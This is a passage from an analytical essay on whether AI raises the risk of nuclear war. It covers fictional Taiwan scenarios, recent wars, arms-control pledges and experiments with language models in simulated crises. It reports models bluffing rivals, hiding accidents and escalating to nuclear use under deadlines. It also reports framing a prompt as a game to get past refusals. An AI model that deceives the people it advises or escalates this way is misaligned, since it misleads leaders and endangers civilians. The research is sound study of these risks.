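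AI could strengthen the paradox by making limited attacks look precise and controllable. Johnson cites Robert Jervis's comparison to the game of chicken, which better brakes do not make safer because the drivers go faster. Similarly, a government with better warning and intelligence might take more risks. Those risks could offset the improvement in safety, though the comparison does not show by how much.

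### A fictional war over Taiwan

Johnson uses two fictional stories to challenge the red-line model. In the first, set in 2030, the United States and China have both connected AI advisers to their nuclear command systems. Relations are already terrible, and US officials have just visited Taiwan. The table lists the main links in the story.

| Time | What happens | Whether the link needs AI |
|---|---|---|
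| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese autonomous vessel | No, crewed vessels collide too |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and staged incidents push the crisis past Beijing's threshold for action | Probably, to do so in 20 minutes |
| 07:15 | Cyberattacks increase and Chinese mobile nuclear launchers move | No |
| 07:20 to 07:25 | The US AI recommends a show of force, and the White House approves a bomber flight | Only for the speed |
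| 07:35 to 07:45 | The Chinese AI warns of a US attack and recommends a conventional first strike | Only for the speed |
| 07:50 | Chinese leaders approve the strike | No, but trust in the AI makes approval likelier |
| From 07:55 | The US AI recommends a limited nuclear response, and leaders on both sides authorise nuclear use | No, but trust in the AI makes approval likelier |

Millions of people die. People approve every major attack, so the AI systems enable the attacks and the final human orders trigger them. Human advisers could have made each of the mistakes, but AI adds speed and advice that leaders accept without enough checking.

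The speed is an assumption, however. A bomber from Guam would need about three hours to reach the Taiwan Strait, by which time the nuclear exchange in the story would have begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), a similar collision leads to nuclear war within 48 hours instead of about 90 minutes, which would leave far more time to communicate and reconsider. The earlier version also dates the collision to June and the nuclear exchange to December, although the two are supposed to be only hours apart.

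A real collision suggests that Johnson's story could have gone differently. In April 2001, a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days while the governments negotiated, and neither side attacked the other. Relations were better then than in the story, which is consistent with the idea that tension makes escalation more likely.

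In the second story, China invades Taiwan. Chinese drones lose contact with their controllers and attack a US aircraft carrier on their own. A US bomber then strikes a naval base that houses Chinese nuclear missile submarines. China's leaders think the United States is trying to destroy their nuclear deterrent, so they attack US bases and explode a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific near Hawaii.

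AI matters more here because no person decides to attack the carrier, though a Chinese commander might well have attacked it anyway during an invasion. The strike on the submarine base makes the war nuclear. The Pentagon authorises that strike, and it would be just as dangerous with ordinary bombers.

Stories like these can show that a sequence of events is possible and what it depends on. A planner who reads the second one, for example, might take submarine bases off a list of conventional targets. But the stories cannot show that the sequence is likely. If each of the six steps after the collision in the first story had an even chance of happening, only one collision in 64 would lead to nuclear war, and nobody knows the real chances. Johnson says the stories are meant to test assumptions rather than to predict, but also that they support the brinkmanship model. The second claim goes too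 far, because a writer decides how a story ends. Both stories also assume intense hostility from the start, so they cannot test whether AI would be dangerous without it.

### The 2026 war against Iran

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel is a case of heavy AI use without nuclear use. According to AI Frontiers, US and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts, including their own forces and possible targets. Iran used it to track and target ships and helicopters. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. One military analysis called this contest a "90-second war" that lasted several months.

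The war somewhat supports the view that AI alone does not cause nuclear use. The United States and Israel both had nuclear weapons, and neither used them despite fast, AI-assisted fighting. The war is also weak evidence against the fear that a government would use nuclear weapons to shorten a conventional war, which was the choice posed in the survey about Iran that Slovic and Lin describe.

But the war is a weak test of the enabler claim, because most of the dangerous conditions were missing. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders could not face a choice between using them and losing them, and no US president had to wonder whether an Iranian missile was the start of a nuclear attack. Even if AI had tripled the chance of nuclear use, from an invented 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the war would still have had a 99.7 per cent chance of staying conventional, instead of 99.9 per cent, and we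 cannot tell those two chances apart from the outcome of one war.

The same fighting against a nuclear-armed state would have been far more dangerous. An AI system that helps find hidden missile launchers is useful in a war with Iran, but in a war with North Korea, Kim Jong Un would know that it might find his nuclear missiles.

### Korea

North Korea has a small arsenal, a single decision-maker and few ways to communicate with its enemies. Its 2022 law threatens automatic nuclear retaliation for certain kinds of attack, and a conventional attack guided by AI could look like one of them. Nazir and Imtiaz call North Korea an especially bad setting for AI-assisted crisis management because outsiders know little about how it makes decisions.

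Using more AI will not reveal much about Kim Jong Un's intentions if there is little reliable evidence to analyse. North Korea might be less exposed to some AI dangers, since its leader does not face an independent press broadcasting fakes and demanding revenge. No recent Korean crisis is a good test of either possibility.

### Relations among the nuclear powers in late 2026

Worsening political relations have made AI errors more dangerous. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that no agreement replaced the New START treaty after it expired in February. The war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal were the main obstacles. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text.

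France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and extend more protection to its neighbours. Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers and radars have brought conventional war closer to Russia's nuclear forces. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, only two years after its previous test there. In August, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States would focus on "limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a conventional war. North Korea continues to develop its missiles, and US and Israeli attacks have so far failed to end Iran's nuclear programme.

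In South Asia, the ceasefire between India and Pakistan left their dispute over Kashmir unresolved. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how the two countries' different accounts of the crisis could affect the next one. Both may have learned that they can bomb each other's air bases without causing a nuclear war. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to start "where [India and Pakistan] left it on May 10th".

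### Whether AI makes the rivalries worse

If competition over AI increases hostility, AI would make crises more frequent as well as more dangerous.

The strongest case is the rivalry between the United States and China, because AI is one of the things they are competing over. AI Frontiers quotes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future", while China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead. Such language could make each side see the other's progress as a threat. But governments also use it to justify spending, and it does not show that AI has made either country more willing to fight.

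Elsewhere, the evidence is weaker. The disputes over Kashmir, Taiwan and Korea date from the 1940s, and the obstacles to replacing New START concerned Ukraine and warheads. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Sahni said the Indian army was adding a large language model designed for military use. Pakistan may respond with its own tools, but here the fighting seems to have driven the interest in AI more than the reverse.

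AI propaganda could also prolong hostility. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported in April that Pakistani accounts were still producing deepfakes about the conflict and that the Indian government was still publishing rebuttals. This might make compromise less popular, though Indian and Pakistani politicians and television channels have long inflamed opinion without AI.

Concern about AI has even produced a little cooperation, such as the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control. Perry World House thinks governments might find it easier to agree on nuclear uses of AI than on traditional arms control. It also argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, which would give governments years to negotiate.

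AI has probably made the US-Chinese rivalry somewhat worse, but there is little evidence that it has affected the others much. In South Asia, another attack like the one at Pahalgam still seems more likely to start the next crisis than a deepfake or a rival's new software.

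## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Recent wars have shown how armies use AI to find targets, but not what AI would advise a leader considering nuclear weapons. To find out, researchers have placed large language models in simulated crises and recorded their choices. These simulations are the main direct evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend, but most cast the model as the leader, so the results do not apply directly to advisers.

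Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of a single model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases countries used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis near Taiwan that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant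 difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 newer models in 2025, including Claude 3.5, o1 and o3-mini.

### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through longer crises, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

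On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced an action and separately chose the one it would take, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions, described only in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

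The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time, but that average would have been a poor guide for rivals because reliability varied by model and level of conflict. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, around the point where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time, so rivals that relied on its early signals underestimated what it would do. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

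Payne also added accidents. Any move at the level of a nuclear alert or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the change was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the rival about them, but none did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, a mistake Jervis described in human leaders.

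All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, battlefield nuclear strikes in one and a final warning in the other, but an accident turned it into an attack on cities. Payne set the odds of an accident himself, so the games cannot show how often this would happen in reality. They illustrate that a single accident can cause all-out war when a player plans to stop one or two steps short of it.

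Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the rival back down. The other side reduced its level of force on the next turn after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the level of nuclear signalling or above. In roughly 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even the purely symbolic ones. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions.

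### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 was cautious in the nine games that had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. It played six sides in these games, counting both sides of the game against itself, and reached the level of battlefield nuclear use on only one. It lost all four games against other models. In the 12 games with a fixed deadline, it played eight sides, reached the level of battlefield nuclear use on all of them and won six.

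GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled its rivals. Shortly before one of GPT-5.2's attacks, Gemini noticed the warning signs but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. Gemini's written reasoning included the line "A clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing", where Alpha was GPT-5.2's side.

The numbers are small, but if the results for each side were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. A more serious problem is that the deadline games also had different stories. In one, defeat meant the destruction of the government, and in another the prompt said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

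The models also reacted differently when told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Gemini started an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. Claude began another game by pulling its forces back. It reasoned that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could cause a war, doubts similar to those that helped end the false alarms of the Cold War.

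### What the reported 95 per cent means

Most press coverage of Payne's study focused on the figure of 95 per cent. Payne uses it for the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, and also for the share in which at least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use. Reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games therefore match the paper. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne's summary that "almost all games" saw battlefield nuclear weapons deployed. Singer's statement in AI Frontiers that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" is wrong, because the figure is a share of games.

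But a game counted if either side made even one such move. The rate was lower for each model taken separately, at 86 per cent for Claude, 79 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. The share of moves at this level was lower still, at most roughly one in nine. Payne lists 28 such moves before the last turn of a game, and if both sides had also gone this far on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 moves.

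The category also includes some threats. Its lowest step is a limited nuclear strike, but at some higher steps a country only threatens to destroy cities. A side that made only such a threat would still count as having used nuclear weapons.

Payne's study doesn't show that the models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, though Singer also says a New York Post headline making that claim is accurate. The study had no human players, and the wargames that Schneider and colleagues ran with people had scenarios and rules too different for a direct comparison.

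### Asking models for a recommendation

A test from August 2026 is closer to what an adviser would do. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 short scenarios written by experts. The 76 scenarios about escalation offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country receiving the advice. They asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

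No model recommended using nuclear weapons in as many as 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The table shows how agreement varied.

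| Model | Questions on which all five answers agreed | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation more often than the other models did, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than they did, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

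Inconsistency could matter a good deal in a headquarters where many people use the same software. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked the same question. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers ask separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will see it, possibly without knowing that others got a different answer.

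The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. When the prompt included added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the idea of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

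The format is artificial, since a real adviser could propose talks or ask for more information. When the researchers let models reject all the options in a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues also collected no answers from human experts, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 8 or 23 per cent is high.

### One model, very different results

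In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a much starker problem. The model advises a country on the last move of what the prompt calls an academic game. Only that country has nuclear weapons, a launch is certain to win, and the enemy cannot retaliate. The prompt says the leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

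GPT-5.2 took part in this test, in Payne's games and in the benchmark, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | On 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country until a fixed final turn | On 8 of 8 sides |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | In under 2% of answers |
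| Touchent, in English | Advise on one move in a game that a launch always wins | In 100% of runs |

The different units explain only part of the gap, even though a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. If GPT-5.2 had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would use nuclear weapons in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games, not in all of them. Eleven turns is the average length of Payne's games with deadlines. So GPT-5.2 has no single rate of nuclear use that a government could look up before buying it.

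Other models were sensitive to details that should not matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's runs when its country was already winning. When it was also instructed to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent. When it was instructed to reason in Japanese, with the prompt still in English, it launched in 37 per cent. Touchent suggests the rate was lower because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centres on their victims, and Claude's reasoning in Japanese did refer more often to moral consequences. This explanation is plausible but hard to check without the training data.

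Changing the language is not a reliable safeguard either. When it was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in most runs whatever the language. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its country was level or ahead, but it launched in 90 per cent of runs when its country was losing.

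### Competing explanations for the escalation

The rules of the games may explain most of the escalation. Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and the scenarios included warnings that backing down would lose allies or invite more challenges. A model that never conceded may simply have been trying to win. But the rules can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 played itself under the same rules for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

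*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries led by AI players. They do not name the models they used. The players found ways out of the crisis when they set their own aims, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. But when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

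They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so either this or the players' goals could explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the two causes. Even if goals are the cause, the problem would remain in real use, because a government in a crisis has goals and would probably tell its adviser what they are.

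Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to training texts as a reason language models escalate in simulated crises. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on published texts would learn the threats but not the doubts.

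In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened in the game, which supports the idea that models can repeat their training texts. But training texts cannot be the whole explanation either. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early US military wargames in which computer programs that replaced human players also used nuclear weapons more than people did, although nobody had trained the programs on books about strategy. The models in the benchmark were presumably trained on much the same literature as Payne's models, yet they almost never recommended nuclear use.

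Safety training also seems to matter. The most aggressive model in Rivera and colleagues' study was the version of GPT-4 that lacked it. Payne suspects that such training kept GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline meant that restraint would lead to defeat, but only OpenAI has the information to test this.

The models may also escalate because they treat the crisis as fiction. The leaders in Payne's simulation closely resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, so a model could easily recognise the scenario as an exercise. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and those models escalated too, though the instruction may not have made them treat the crisis as real. If a model behaves differently when it treats a crisis as real, researchers cannot fully learn how from a simulation. It could be more likely or less likely to escalate, since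 Touchent found that some models refused to answer once the question no longer looked like a game.

### Whether users can make the advice safer

If small changes in a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other changes should be able to make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In one version, they told the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, which cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and its nuclear actions to zero. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent.

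Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a careful user can reduce escalation in at least one model with almost no effort. But it did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, and a model that always recommends restraint could give bad advice to a country facing an aggressor. The method also depends on the user wanting restraint. An official who favours an attack could write a prompt that encourages escalation, and the leader who receives the recommendation might never see the prompt.

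### Using the simulations to study nuclear war

Some researchers see the models mainly as a way to study escalation. Leo Keay, who wrote the RUSI article, thinks abstract games like Payne's reveal little about real escalation. Keay gives models detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, along with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, and runs each scenario hundreds of times.

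In these simulations, the first country to use nuclear weapons usually did so when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was in doubt. Nuclear use tended to stay limited, and the simulations most often ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage. Keay reports that exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for first use. However, the models had been given insights from wargames and may have reproduced what people already thought, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

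Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to call such simulations wargames, because wargames are meant to study how people make decisions under pressure and a game between models produces data only about models. They would use AI to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond and search the notes afterwards for patterns, but leave the decisions to people. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so researchers need to study both.

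Panda and Reddie have the better argument about predicting what human leaders would do. Running a model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that model's behaviour, but any bias the model has will appear in every run. The simulations are more useful for finding sequences of events that planners had overlooked, which people can then examine on their merits.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

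Singer's main objection to these studies is that no government would let a model decide on nuclear war. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, but studies the models because they could influence decisions in other ways, such as by assessing how an enemy will react. In that role, inconsistent advice is more worrying than any particular rate of nuclear use. A leader could allow for an adviser known to be hawkish more easily than for one whose advice changes with the language, the deadline or an instruction that a junior officer added to the prompt.

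None of these studies measured how a model's advice affects the person who receives it. A leader might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or might follow it because of automation bias. A direct test would put experienced officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research of this kind. The simulations show that a model could give a leader dangerous advice, but not how much that advice would raise the chance of nuclear use.

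These simulations are even weaker evidence about AI as a trigger. The models could launch weapons because the researchers had given them that power, and whether a government would do the same is a political question that can't be settled by simulation. The automated systems that states have built or threatened to build are also quite different from language models, so a model's behaviour in a crisis game doesn't indicate whether a system with fixed rules, such as Perimeter, would fire by mistake.

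## Which safeguards address a trigger and which an enabler

A promise to leave nuclear launches to people would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter. It would do much less to stop a leader from ordering a launch because software produced a wrong assessment of the enemy. Preventing that means changing earlier steps, such as which targets the armed forces attack, which warnings reach the leader and how long the leader has to think.

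### What governments have promised

The promises cover different steps between a warning and a launch. The understanding that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", while the 2022 statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States also covers actions that inform it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, note that the 2022 statement also promises procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. That promise bears more directly on AI as an enabler than the others do.

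In 2023 the United States dropped the human-control pledge from a wider declaration on military AI. Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons feared the pledge would make using these weapons look legitimate if a human made the decision. More than 60 countries accepted the 2022 wording at a 2024 summit on military AI, but China, which attended, did not.

The US Congress has put a similar principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The section states a policy rather than imposing a ban with penalties, and it mostly concerns the final stage, where crews check and execute an order.

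The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). The Assembly demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

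| State | Pledge of human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 statement, 2024 summit text, Biden-Xi understanding | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 statement, 2024 summit text | Against |
| France | 2022 statement, 2024 summit text | Against |
| China | Biden-Xi understanding | Abstained |
| Pakistan | 2024 summit text | Abstained |
| India | No clear official position | Abstained |
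| Russia | No clear official position | Against |
| Israel | No clear official position | Against |
| North Korea | No clear official position; its law threatens automatic retaliation | Against |

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes the reasons some of these governments gave. Russia said the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside NC3, which is close to the argument that AI is an enabler.

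These votes do not show that any of the nine wants a machine to launch its weapons. The resolution even cites the American, British, Chinese and French pledges with approval. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the governments did not want to create expectations about how they run their nuclear forces.

Russia's position is less reassuring than those of the other major powers. In December 2024 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because AI had not been fully studied. He was judging present technology, so better software could change that judgement.

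### What "human control" means and who could check it

A person is "in the loop" if a system cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless the person stops it. If the person is dead or cut off, an in-the-loop system does nothing, while an on-the-loop system launches. Su and colleagues find that governments have not agreed on which of these, if either, counts as human control.

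The debate about conventional autonomous weapons has produced a fuller standard. According to a 2024 UN report summarised by Su and colleagues, operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets and interrupt the system. A president who sees only an attack warning and a confidence score might not meet that standard, despite having full authority. But states disagree about the standard even for conventional weapons. Russia rejects any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement", while the United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than its promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

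A promise of human control would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a system that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of code, which a government could change after the inspectors left. If the government let inspectors read the code, they might find flaws that their own country could exploit.

However, verification may matter less here than in most arms control. A country that keeps people in charge of its launches still avoids accidental launches of its own if its rival automates, whereas a country that gives up missiles becomes weaker if its rival cheats. Most governments therefore have a reason to keep the pledge whatever others do. But a pledge would be least reliable from a government that fears an attack on its leaders and sees automation as its only way to guarantee retaliation.

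The greater weakness is that a government can keep the promise and still be in danger. Suppose AI software combines satellite and radar data during a war and wrongly reports forty incoming missiles. Officers pass the report on, the president chooses one of three responses ranked by the software, and crews launch nuclear missiles. People took part at every step, and a person made "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 statement might forbid this, but only if preparing the warning counts as "critical to informing" the decision and human involvement means more than passing a report along.

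NTI makes the same objection, asking what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments or need AI just to keep up. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said of AI's spread into early warning and reconnaissance that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

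In the earlier formula, a pledge can lower T and the machine's share of U, but it has almost no effect on E, the chance that a crisis turns into dangerous fighting.

### Keeping a conventional war away from nuclear forces

Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, targeting software could be blocked from assigning a weapon to an early-warning radar or a missile submarine base until a senior official approved. This would keep such a target from being overlooked in a list of hundreds during a fast war. A firebreak could also make a drone that had lost contact with its operators turn back before reaching a nuclear base.

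A firebreak would not stop leaders who want to hit the target. Before India's 2025 strike on Nur Khan air base, which Kimball cites as an example of the danger, software would at most have prompted India's leaders to confirm the attack.

The software also needs data on which sites are nuclear. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every year since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. A similar exchange covering mobile launchers or command bunkers would be much harder to agree on, because an enemy could use the list to target a first strike. Without such an exchange, each side would have to rely on its own intelligence, and the most secret sites would be the most likely to be missing from the data.

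Governments could also reduce entanglement by giving nuclear forces their own satellites, bases and communication links. An enemy that wanted to weaken conventional missile defences would then have less reason to attack the satellites that warn of a nuclear strike. But if it did attack them, the victim would have more reason to suspect that a nuclear strike was coming.

Building separate systems takes years and a lot of money, so a government cannot do it once a crisis has begun. Separation also makes nuclear forces easier to identify. The United States may be moving away from separation. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who in October 2024 saw potential in AI "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". His successor said in March 2026 that AI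 was "now integral" to the command's mission.

### Hotlines and notices for autonomous systems

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an autonomous vessel strayed into a rival's waters today, its owner could use such a line to explain that the vessel had malfunctioned, but a government that had sent the vessel on purpose could give the same explanation.

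Notices agreed before a crisis would make the explanation easier to believe. For example, two navies could tell each other that their uncrewed vessels stop and show a particular light when they lose contact with their operators. A captain who saw this would have some evidence of a fault and know not to treat the vessel as an attacker. The owner could also agree in advance not to retaliate if the other side disabled a stray vessel. A government could still fake a malfunction to test its rival's defences, but if it did so repeatedly, the rival would stop believing the signal.

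Su and colleagues suggest building on three existing agreements to cover autonomous systems, including those underwater, where missile submarines hide. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972 and for dangerous military activities in 1989. China, France, Russia and the United States have joined a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters in the western Pacific.

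In *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, Wan recommends that governments also discuss which actions they regard as escalatory. This could help with cyberattacks and attacks in space, where states have little shared experience. If a government knew that its rival regarded any intrusion into a warning network as the start of a nuclear attack, it might leave that network alone. But some states, including Russia, prefer ambiguity, and a precise threshold can look like permission to do anything short of it.

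### Catching an error before the leader acts

Fail-safe reviews regularly and independently examine nuclear forces and related systems for ways they could cause accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States began one in 2022. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover AI. It argues that AI undermines assumptions that past reviews relied on, such as that a system will behave largely as its designers intended.

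Reviewers could trace where each AI system's output goes. They might find that an estimate from a conventional intelligence program reaches the nuclear warning centre without a label showing that software produced it. They could also feed the system a false attack and see who notices. A review like this in 1979 might have revealed that test software could reach NORAD's live displays. Fewer such faults would then remain when a crisis came.

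A review describes a system at one moment, however, and developers may update the software a month later. NTI also notes that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, as well as permission to see secret systems. Its findings would probably be secret too, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had acted on them.

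Training could help the people who receive a warning, though a president can practise far less often than a watch officer. Exercises could include confident but false outputs and have officers ask which sensors support an alarm and whether those sensors are independent. The results for West Point cadets give some hope, but the cadets also rejected much correct advice, so training has to teach people when to doubt a machine, not just to doubt it more.

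Kimball's most far-reaching proposal is to move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. If a country plans to retaliate only after warheads have exploded, it can wait out a false warning of missiles half an hour away and see that none arrive. This protects against more kinds of mistakes than any other measure here, because it works whether the error came from AI, a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds, and even if the leader fully believes the warning.

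The main objection to a slower response is that it may weaken deterrence. If an enemy thought the forces left after an attack could not retaliate, waiting might even encourage it to attack. This problem is serious for a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal. For the United States, which has missile submarines at sea, the gain in safety looks larger than the loss of deterrence. Yet Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures seem increasingly committed to them.

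Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A state that kept to this would not use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war. Pakistan, with its weaker conventional forces, would find that hard to accept.

### Distrust, secrecy and unresolved disputes

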